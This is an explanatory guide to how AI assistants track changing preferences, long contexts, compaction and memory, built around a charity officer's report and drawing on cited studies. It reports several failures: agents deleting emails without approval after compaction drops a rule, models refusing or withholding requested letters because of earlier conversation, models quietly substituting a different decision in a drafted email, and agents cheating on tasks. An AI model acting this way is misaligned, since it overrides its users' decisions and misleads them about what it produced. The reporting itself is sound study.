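Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the officer still wants chapters to open with a summary, and answering a question takes the officer two minutes. If a wrong opening means 20 minutes of rewriting, guessing adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes of work on average, so the assistant should ask. If the officer can swap the opening in three minutes, guessing adds only 0.6 minutes on average, so the assistant should just write the chapter. Even if the two openings were equally likely, guessing would add 1.5 minutes on average with the three-minute fix, which is still less than the time needed to answer a question.

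The researchers built this rule into an assistant that used a language model to supply the estimates. They tested it on simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a second test, on ambiguous questions, the assistant relied more on corrections when users could give them after seeing an answer. The users were all simulated, and real people may be less patient or less consistent.

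Ordinary models don't seem to make this trade-off on their own. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set GPT-5.4 mini to reason for longer, it asked very few questions and apparently used the extra reasoning to polish its answer. So the officer shouldn't expect a higher reasoning setting to make the assistant check its assumptions.

The best question depends on what the assistant is unsure about. *Vision* (2026), which discusses assistants that act unprompted, separates doubt about a general preference from doubt about the present situation. It adds that waiting for more evidence is sometimes better. If the officer has rewritten one opening as a story, the assistant could ask whether all chapters should now start that way or whether this one has different readers. It could also write the next chapter as before and see whether the officer makes the same edit again.

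An assistant should leave some choices to the user even when it could guess the answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference for short answers made models more likely to pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off, and that the user couldn't see why. Knowing that someone prefers short answers doesn't help a model predict which option they would choose.

In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less obvious drawback to asking users about their preferences. Participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a dinner. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then got three responses, two of which broke a requirement plainly listed on the screen. For instance, a smart lock might take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed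 within one.

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and checked less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was in a part that no question had covered.

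This behaviour is partly reasonable. The responses did fit people's preferences better after the questions, and people accepted more of the correct ones, 76% against 61%. The comparison between parts has the same complication, because the assistant matched the user's preference only in the parts it had asked about. But a response that suits someone's taste can still break a requirement, and the participants seem to have taken a good fit with their preferences as a sign that the requirements were met. If the assistant asks whether chapter 6 should open with a story, the officer still has to check that the chapter gives the budget as £2.1 million.

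The officer can avoid most of this by announcing the change. "Open each chapter with a short story about someone we helped" takes a few seconds to type, and a sentence like it helped GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 more than any search or note-taking method helped the models that used them. The announcement should name only the new preference, since mentioning the old one can lead the assistant to return to it, and the officer should make the same change in the instruction file. People don't always notice that their preferences have shifted, so two edits in the same direction are a good moment for the assistant to ask about it.

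## When the history grows long or is summarised

The model rereads the session's history at each turn, and every correction or new preference the officer announces makes that history longer. In week one, the officer wrote "ask me before changing any figure". That rule can lose its effect as the session grows, because the model may make poorer use of a long history even while all of it fits in the context window. Once the history no longer fits, the product has to remove or summarise part of it, which can also weaken or remove the rule.

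### Long histories that still fit

A 2023 experiment gave models a set of documents and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and dropped by more than 30% when it was in the middle, a pattern now known as "lost in the middle". *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which summarises this work, also describes a 2025 test by the company Chroma in which all 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse as their input grew from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens.

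*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models. The strongest, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, could find a stated fact in 512,000 tokens almost every time. They did much worse at state tracking, a harder problem that requires working out the current state of something after a long series of changes. In one task, the model reads code files and a long series of edits, then has to reproduce a few lines as they appear after the edits.

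State tracking gets worse at quite modest lengths. To combine tasks with different scales, the researchers measure each score in standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 2.04 at 8,000 tokens to 0.82 at 128,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28. At 512,000 tokens, even the strongest models often did no better than a simple guess on three of the six tasks. The researchers told the models not to solve the tasks with code, so an agent that can run a script may do better.

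The model only has to recall the spelling rule, because the officer stated it once and never changed it. Using the right budget figure requires state tracking, since the model has to work out which of several values is current.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' performance drops as the input approaches the longest advertised windows. Its overall score averages results over all lengths up to a limit. Raising that limit from 128,000 to 1 million tokens lowered the score by an average of 24.3% across 26 models, by 21% for GPT-5.2 and by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. When an input exceeds a model's window, the test cuts text from the middle, so part of the average drop comes from missing text. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 1-million-token window, so missing text hardly explains its fall from 85 to 50 on retrieval. The retrieval task plants eight related passages in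 the text, which makes it harder than finding a single fact and more like finding the right budget figure among several drafts.

A model's usable length depends on the task. The best models can find a distinctive fact in at least half of a 1-million-token window. But they lose track of changing details by 128,000 tokens, and some confuse similar details at longer lengths. Neither test includes GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better.

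Length may not always be the cause. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points when the documents they answered questions about grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. But in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), where models handle many separate items in one request, padding each item with irrelevant text more than doubled the length and barely changed the success rate. Adding more items lowered it. If the same holds for long projects, thirty small decisions may give the officer's assistant more trouble than a hundred pages of accounts.

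### What products do when the window fills

The crudest solution is to cut the oldest turns. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the five most recent turns of long histories, and almost no rule from the first message survived.

Agents can also clear old tool output, which often takes up most of the context window. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe doing this in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. After each turn, the software keeps the most recent tool output, about 40,000 tokens, and replaces anything older with a short note that the content has been removed. It leaves the tool's name and the request in place.

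This leaves the officer's messages unchanged, so the instruction "ask me before changing any figure" survives. The table labels may be lost, because the assistant saw them only when it opened an old report. It can reopen the report, but only if it realises it needs to.

Hiding old tool output from a model can improve its work or make it worse, depending on the agent program. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, tested this with the same model in two programs. The share of software problems it solved rose by 17.4 percentage points in one program and fell by 28.3 in the other.

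Compaction goes further and replaces the conversation as well. The details differ between products, but it usually works like this:

1. After each turn, the software compares the length of the history with a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches the limit, the software adds a message asking the model for a summary. The prompt from Codex CLI, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, asks for progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, the remaining steps, and any critical data.
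3. The software starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some products also keep recent turns or current files word for word. The set-up in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task and the agent's last step.
4. The model carries on from there. Codex CLI tells it that "another language model started to solve this problem" and wrote the summary. At the next compaction, the model summarises this summary along with everything that has happened since.

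Suppose the officer's session reaches the limit in week two. The summary might say:

- Chapters 1 to 5 are drafted, and chapter 6 is half finished.
- The readers are donors, and the text uses British spelling.
- The budget is £2.1 million.
- Next: finish chapter 6, then make the figures consistent throughout.

Every line is true, but the rule about asking first is gone. The officer types "carry on". The assistant finds 1,840 volunteers in chapter 3 and 1,804 in the accounts, and changes the chapter to match. It may not know that the officer had used a later count on purpose.

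If the summary had left out the budget instead, the assistant could have found it in the accounts, but the rule was only in the conversation. The officer may still see the rule on the screen, which makes the change to chapter 3 look like plain disobedience.

### Which instructions survive

Salle and colleagues measured how many rules were missing from the summaries made while an agent rebuilt an existing program from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

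Summaries dropped an average of 0.51 rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 2.73 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the gap may be because the GPT models compacted more often, since later summaries drop more rules. The agents that cheated were already doing so before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain why they started.

Despite this loss, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well when they compacted often as when they compacted rarely, because the agent could reread its files and continue working. A user who judges the assistant by its progress may therefore not notice that it has lost the rules.

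Salle and colleagues also used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. "Ask me before changing any figure" would fall into one of the last two groups. A summary is meant to help the model continue, which it can do without such a rule.

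Wang and colleagues report a far lower figure, with 17% of rules surviving on average. They put one of 15 rules in the first user message of a long history, had a model compact the history and checked the summary for the rule. Most of the summarising models were small, and many histories were separate conversations joined together, about 128 per history on average in the set made from ordinary chats. Omitting a rule from the first conversation could therefore be reasonable, since it might no longer apply to the last. The 81% from real sessions is probably the better guide to current coding agents, although it covers a single compaction.

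Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that were already part of real software tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them, so the artificial histories don't fully explain the lower figure.

Their controlled tests better show what helps a model keep a rule. In one set of histories, the models kept about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000. They usually kept rules near the end more often than those in the middle or at the start, which differs from the "lost in the middle" pattern. With one of the better summarisers, calling the rule an important constraint raised the share kept from 24.4% to 38.3%. Repeating the rule also helped, up to a point.

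*Governance Decay* (2026) provides good evidence that losing a rule from the context changes what an assistant does. In the main test, no model broke a policy that was in its context window, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of cases. When the researchers edited the summaries given to one model, GLM, it broke the policy in 60% of cases with the policy removed and in none with the policy restored. GLM also obeyed the policy every time in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, though that is too short to rule out an effect of length in much longer sessions.

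### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). It started deleting messages anyway (Fortune, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that the agent had lost the instruction during compaction.

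That explanation is Yue's own, but Wang and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox and a nearly identical instruction. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted user then said something like "continue" without approving any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

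The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Losing the instruction made deletions much more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most sessions without it.

Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. It may not have prevented them all partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional email. Likewise, if the officer repeats "ask me before changing any figure" after a summary that says "make the figures consistent", the assistant has two conflicting instructions.

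### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately and add them back, word for word, each time the history is summarised. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting rule to a list, which captured 90% to 95% of the rules. A model then had to choose between two actions, one of which broke the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, where guessing would give 50%, and 93% to 96% of the time when the list was added.

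Prompting the summariser specifically to keep such rules is a weaker solution than the separate list. In histories made from ordinary chats, this preserved fewer than 40% of the rules, while the list captured 90.3%. A product that uses such a list also needs a way to remove rules, or the assistant will keep following ones the user has withdrawn.

The officer can get much the same effect by putting the rule in the project's instruction file, if the product reloads the file after compaction. If the officer doesn't know whether it does, they can repeat the rule after each compaction, which takes little effort. In products that show the summary, the officer can also read it and correct any next step that conflicts with the rule.

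### Keeping a written project state

The assistant can keep facts and decisions in a project-state file, a short document that it updates as the work proceeds. For the annual report, the file would list the chapters the officer has approved, where the current figures are, which decisions are final and what comes next. It would also note that chapter 3 uses a later volunteer count, since the assistant couldn't learn this from the accounts.

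The evidence for such files is mostly indirect. GPT-5.4 kept its scores even after 16 or more compactions in tasks where its progress was saved on disk. A state file also reduces some of the state tracking the model has to do, because it can look up the current budget instead of working it out from the conversation.

Saving the complete history is a poor substitute for keeping a short state file. Salle and colleagues had the software write the full history to a file before each compaction and mention the file in the summary. On a test of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 out of 1. An agent can read a one-page state file every time, but it searches a file of several hundred thousand tokens only if it detects that something may be missing.

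### Splitting the work among agents

If one subagent checks the accounts and another drafts chapter 6, the main window fills more slowly and needs fewer compactions. But each subagent will follow "ask me before changing any figure" only if its task description repeats the rule. Salle and colleagues leave a direct comparison with compaction to future work.

In a related method, context folding, a single agent branches off to do a subtask and then keeps only a summary of the result. *SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for folding and ordinary compaction with the same model. Folding solved 58.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and compaction solved 55.0%. Folding also took more steps, about 97 per problem compared with 75 for compaction.

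### Learning what to compress

Gao and colleagues trained coding agents to manage their own history. Their system, SWE-MeM, gives the agent a tool it can use at any time to replace any stretch of earlier steps with a summary. The agent picks the first and last steps to replace, writes the summary and notes what remains to be done. It might compress a long error log immediately but keep a piece of code it will need later. The original task always stays in the context window.

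To create training examples, the researchers had GPT-5.1 decide when compression would help and write the summaries, while the agent's own model did the programming. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve both skills together. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified:

| Set-up | Window in tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
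| No compression | 32,000 | 38.6% |
| No compression | 256,000 | 51.6% |
| Untrained agent, with a proprietary model handling compression | 32,000 | 58.4% |
| Agent trained on examples | 32,000 | 58.8% |
| Agent also trained by reinforcement learning | 32,000 | 60.2% |

An agent with a small, well-managed context window did better than one with eight times the space and no management. Most of the gain appeared before any training, when another model decided how to manage the window, although that model's notes may also have helped with the programming. Training let the agent work without the other model. The final version used about 5% fewer tokens than the ordinary agent but took 23.5% more steps.

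### Checking whether stored information still holds

MemTrace, built by Xu and colleagues, adds a memory around the model without changing the model itself. Whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, such as an edit or a test, MemTrace stores a permanent record of it and of the state of the files involved. It also notes when a later record confirms, corrects or replaces an earlier one. After the window has filled and the agent starts afresh, MemTrace restores only records that are relevant to the next step, have not been replaced and are still supported by the files they depend on.

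On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, MemTrace raised the share of tasks solved with Codex CLI from 35.4% to 56.6%. Storing and searching the records without the links between them gave 32.1%, slightly worse than Codex CLI's own compaction. Adding the links raised this to 44.2%, and also tracking the current files raised it to 56.6%. Records go out of date quickly in such work. In a separate analysis, the agent later changed at least one relevant file for 57% of old records.

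The advantage was much smaller on another benchmark, SWE-EVO, where MemTrace solved 32 of 46 tasks and hiding old tool output solved 30. MemTrace took 82 minutes per task there, compared with 30 for ordinary Codex CLI, though it was faster than the default in the other agent program. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops memory systems.

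The idea would suit the annual report well. A stored note that the budget is £2.4 million would link to the accounts it came from, and would be marked as out of date when the finance team revised the figure. But the tests of SWE-MeM and MemTrace measure how many programming problems an agent solves, not whether it retains a user's rules, so an agent could do well on them and still change the volunteer count without asking.

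## Carrying information from one session to the next

When the officer starts a new session in week three, the assistant no longer has even the summary it kept after compaction. It will know the rule "ask me before changing any figure" only if the rule is in a project file or in a note that a memory feature supplies. Memory features can lose the rule or keep an outdated one, and a remembered preference can also outweigh the officer's current request.

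### How memory features work

The details differ between products, but information generally reaches a new session in four steps:

1. The product decides what to store. A model picks out whatever seems useful for later, and the user can also ask it to remember something.
2. It writes a note, usually much shorter than the original exchange. Several turns about chapter openings might become "Prefers chapters to open with a summary".
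3. In a later session, it chooses which notes to use. It may load some every time and search for others that resemble the request.
4. It places those notes in the context window, where the model may or may not use them.

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's assistant, Gemini, all work roughly like this, but they store different things and give users different controls. The table draws on Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and the companies' other help pages:

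| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it draws on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions and, on some plans, files and connected apps | Topics it saves during chats, and searches of past chats | Saved facts, past chats and, for some subscribers, connected Google apps |
| What the user can read and edit | A summary, or a list of saved memories | Every saved topic | The saved facts |
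| How to work without it | Start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Turn memory off before the first message | Turn Personal Intelligence off, even partway through a chat |

Claude's list is the easiest to check, because it shows everything in Claude's memory. OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Gemini's Personal Intelligence can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, searches and YouTube history. In March 2026, Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States.

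The products also differ in how they keep projects separate, which matters if the officer is also writing a grant application in another style. In August 2026, Anthropic described each Claude project's memory as separate from everything else. By November, chats in a project also used the user's general memory, and chats outside it could use the project's memory. A user who wants full separation now has to turn off "Use account memory" for that project.

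In ChatGPT, the separation between a project and other chats depends on the plan. On personal and Business plans, chats inside and outside a project can normally draw on each other, but a "project-only" setting prevents this, and shared projects always use it. ChatGPT doesn't show a list of what it remembers from a project. Gemini has notebooks, which hold a project's chats, files and instructions. 9to5Google (2026) describes a switch in each notebook labelled "Use notebook memory".

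### Missing and incomplete notes

Sometimes there is no note because the memory feature was off. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, in most organisations created before 31 October 2026, memory stays off until each member turns it on. If the charity has one of these plans, the officer may be relying on notes that don't exist.

A product may also leave something out on purpose. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health. If the officer mentions having hospital treatment every Friday, Claude may not save the remark and could suggest a Friday deadline in the next session.

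A note can also omit the conditions under which a preference applies. For example, "Prefers chapters to open with a summary" leaves out that the officer wanted the appendix without one. The evidence that this causes mistakes is mostly indirect. In *CUPID*, models often applied a preference from the wrong situation even when given the conversations, and a note that omits the situation can only make this mistake harder to avoid. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 also judged changed preferences less accurately from their own notes than from the conversations.

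### Notes that are out of date

In *STALE*, the test with outdated memories, a later remark implies that an earlier one no longer holds. Sometimes both remarks are about the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In other cases, a change in one fact makes another out of date, as when someone who cycles to work every day breaks a leg.

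The researchers put each pair of remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions. For the cyclist, they are roughly:

- Direct question: does the user still cycle to work?
- False premise: since the user rides a bike every day, can you make a maintenance plan?
- Ordinary request: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over both kinds of change. LightMem and CUPMEM are programs that store and select notes for a model:

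| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified that a fact was outdated, but when a request relied on the outdated fact, it accepted the false premise almost four times out of five. On direct questions, it scored 92% when the earlier and later remarks were about the same fact, and 69% when a change to one fact made another outdated.

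Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one example, the user has got used to life in Portland and later finds a scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday.

Of the five existing memory programs tested, only LightMem did better overall than GPT-4o-mini alone. Storing new information isn't enough if the search ranks old information above it. On direct questions, LightMem's search found the new remark 77.5% of the time, but it ranked the old one first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in only 5.2%.

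The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. It retrieved the three most closely related notes, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those outdated notes for updating. Both versions therefore stayed in the store, leaving the selection to a later search. In the officer's case, the store could hold one note giving the budget as £2.4 million and another giving £2.1 million, with neither marked as current.

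CUPMEM, built by the same researchers, makes that decision when new information arrives. It checks notes on the same subject and related ones, and marks each as current, outdated or uncertain. Its largest improvement over GPT-4o-mini alone was on requests with false premises. On ordinary requests, which are closest to normal use, it was right only 37.5% of the time, though it might do better with a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini.

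### Memory over weeks and months

In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) tested how well memory holds up as notes accumulate. Their test, Memora, simulates ten professionals, such as a designer and a software engineer, over a week, a month and three months. Over three months, each simulated user adds, changes or withdraws information an average of about 1,170 times. The assistant must then recall something, recommend something, or work something out from several sessions, such as how much of a budget is left.

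The score rewards current information and penalises outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − F))

- P = the share of the required current facts that the answer includes
- F = the share of the outdated facts that it avoids
- λ = the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts on the checklist

Suppose the officer asks for the status of the annual report. The answer should give the current budget, deadline and readership, and leave out the old budget and deadline. If it gives all three current facts but also repeats the old budget of £2.4 million, then P = 1, F = 0.5 and λ = 2/5, so the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is rather lenient, because an answer that included both outdated facts would still score 0.6, even though the officer couldn't send it to anyone.

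The table gives average scores out of 100, first for a week of history and then for three months. Four models read as much of the history as fitted in their context windows, while six memory programs supplied notes to GPT-4o-mini:

| Task | Models reading the history | Memory programs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 24.8 → 20.3 | 57.3 → 29.0 |
| Recommend | 48.4 → 49.7 | 53.5 → 39.8 |
| Work something out | 6.0 → 4.1 | 17.6 → 5.2 |

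Memory programs were much better at recall after a week, but their recall score had fallen by about half after three months. They also reused more outdated information as they stored more, which lowered their total score across the three tasks by 18.2 points out of 300 after a week and 29.5 after three months.

Uddin and colleagues checked 75 mistakes by hand, 25 from the best memory program on each of three tasks. In 16 of the 25 bad recommendations, the program had used an outdated preference. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 errors on questions that drew on several sessions. For example, one project summary included the original objectives and deadlines but left out the collaborators and the risk assessment that the user added later.

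Memora is a stress test, with users averaging about 22 sessions a day. The memory programs in both studies ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and neither study tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often those products fail, but the errors are still worth looking for when using them.

### When the past counts for too much

An assistant may also know what the user wants now but resist it because of what the user wanted before. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in. The schema is the assistant's accumulated picture of a user, including how the user tends to behave and what kind of help they want, and lock-in occurs when the assistant lets it override a current instruction without the user's permission.

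Permission matters in this definition. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. An instruction such as "Ask me before changing any figure" gives the assistant similar permission to object.

Yang first collected 118 public reports of AI behaviour involving a user's history or change of direction. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. In another, an assistant cited an earlier remark about poor sleep when it declined an unrelated technical request. People post about striking cases, so the reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

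Yang then tested six models in a controlled setting. A simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex discussed the decision with each model for ten rounds. The executive stood by the decision in some conversations, wavered but came back to it in others, and increasingly regretted it in the rest. The executive then reversed course without giving a reason, and asked for either a letter offering Alex the job back or an announcement ruling that out.

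In a separate scenario, a founder spent ten turns working towards taking a company public, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The table shows what the models did in both:

| Model | Delivered the letter or announcement about Alex | Delivered texts with unrequested changes | Board email: as asked / altered decision / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
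| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (Alex), GPT-5.4 (board) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The earlier conversation clearly caused the difference in Alex's case. When five of the models received the same requests without it, they wrote all 130 texts.

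Claude usually withheld the text and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. Kimi delivered the text more often than not, but when it didn't, it nearly always refused outright. DeepSeek nearly always delivered it, but often added an apology or conciliatory wording that nobody had asked for. The results were worse for the board emails. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote that the company was pausing or delaying its plans, when the founder had decided to stay private.

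Asking for an explanation may not be a fault. A human colleague who had spent an hour helping to build the case against rehiring Alex might well ask what had changed. If the user gave a reason, that might remove much of the resistance, but Yang didn't test this. Changing the decision inside the email is harder to defend, because the founder may not notice.

### Open resistance and quiet substitution

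Yang's third study tested how these responses affect what people go on to do. Its 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each first worked with an assistant on a letter supporting the investment. When a major investor then pulled out, they decided to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were all scripted, and each participant got one of six:

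| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Questioned the decision without citing it | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted writing the letter | 59.6% | 59.6% |
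| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Open resistance from the assistant stopped many people from sending anything, but those who did send something sent what they had asked for. When the assistant substituted a different letter, people sent something about as often as when it complied, and 45 of 60 sent the wrong decision. They also rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision or try to change their mind than the one that complied.

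Some of the 45 may have been content with the substitute. When asked, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still wanted to cancel. But Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell from their answers what they had noticed. Even among participants who got the letter they asked for, 43.3% later said they would rather suspend. Participants had no real money at stake, and they could ask for changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves.

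All of this history came from a single conversation. Yang considers it plausible but untested that stored notes have the same effect. If they do, the officer might decide to permanently drop a programme from the annual report, ask for an email to the trustees, and get one saying the programme will return next year.

Memory may also make an assistant too agreeable, or sycophantic. Yang cites Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that giving a model a stored profile of the user could increase its agreement with that user. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* reports that Anthropic tested whether memory leads to "over-accommodation", but gives no results. An assistant that knows the officer is proud of the opening stories may be a poor judge of whether they work. Stored preferences can also affect unrelated matters, as when a note about liking short answers led models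 to make choices for the user without explaining the trade-offs.

### What to store and when to do without

Since notes can lose their conditions and go out of date, memory is best for lasting facts that apply to most of the user's work. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises asking ChatGPT to save anything it should always keep in mind, because it doesn't retain every detail of past chats. For the officer, a sensible division would be:

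| Information | Where to keep it |
|---|---|
| The officer works for a British charity and uses British spelling in everything | Memory |
| Open each chapter of this report with a story, but not the appendix | The project's instructions |
| Ask before changing any figure | The project's instructions |
| The current budget, final decisions and next steps | The project's files |
| A passing mood, or a preference for one document only | Nowhere |

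A project file is easier to check than a memory feature, and colleagues can read it too, but it still needs maintenance. When the officer uploads new accounts under the same name as the old ones, ChatGPT offers to add the file or skip it, so the officer should delete the old version first.

It makes sense to review the notes when a project starts or ends, and after any big change, such as the new budget. The officer should look for facts that are out of date and preferences that are missing the conditions under which they apply. The officer should also check that the project's memory setting is still right, since a product can change how the setting works.

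Deleting information often takes more than one step. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind a note that came from it. In Gemini, the user has to delete the chats and disconnect any app that contains the information. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" reduces references to something but doesn't delete the source.

At the start of a session, the officer should state the relevant facts and avoid phrases, such as "our £2.4 million budget", that assume old ones.

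Some work is better done without memory. A session with memory off is good for getting criticism of a draft, because the assistant has no record of which parts the officer likes. It also suits work for someone else, whose preferences may differ. Starting fresh also helps when the officer reverses an earlier decision, because the session can include only the new decision and the facts it depends on. Whatever the settings, the officer should check that the email to the trustees says the programme has ended before sending it.

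## How training contributes, and training against these failures

If the officer asks for a finance chapter without saying who will read it, the assistant will usually write one anyway. A common explanation is that developers train assistants mostly on single, complete requests and reward them for the next reply without considering how it affects the project later. Experiments support part of this explanation, but they provide much less evidence about why an assistant drops a spelling rule after 200 turns.

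### Why guessing can earn a higher reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. These scores are called rewards. In one common method, people read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next reply, without seeing how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this leads people to prefer complete answers, even presumptuous ones.

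Suppose there is a 60% chance that the finance chapter is for donors and a 40% chance that it is for trustees. The assistant can draft it for donors or ask who the readers are. Someone who rates only this reply might score the draft at 7 out of 10 and the question at 3, so training would favour the draft.

Now suppose the score depends on the chapter after the second turn. A chapter written for the right readers from the start scores 9, and a draft for the wrong readers that the assistant then patches scores 4. Answering a question costs the officer the equivalent of 1 point. The expected scores are:

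- draft first: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7
- ask first: 9 − 1 = 8

Asking the question now earns a higher reward than drafting immediately. Drafting would earn more if the assistant were more than 80% sure who the readers were, so a reward for the whole conversation favours asking only when the expected benefit outweighs the trouble of asking.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from its tests. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a full program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked what the user needed. A model that rated only the helpfulness of the reply scored the program higher. A correctness check gave both zero, since the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question scored much higher once the researchers simulated the next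 few turns.

### Testing the explanation

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Using short factual questions that can have several meanings, they compared training on ordinary rankings with training on rankings based on whether simulated users got the answer they wanted after replying to a clarifying question. Training on the second kind improved a combined measure of precision and recall by a consistent but modest 4% to 5%. In CollabLLM, rewards that accounted for later turns likewise produced better documents and shorter conversations than rewards for the immediate reply.

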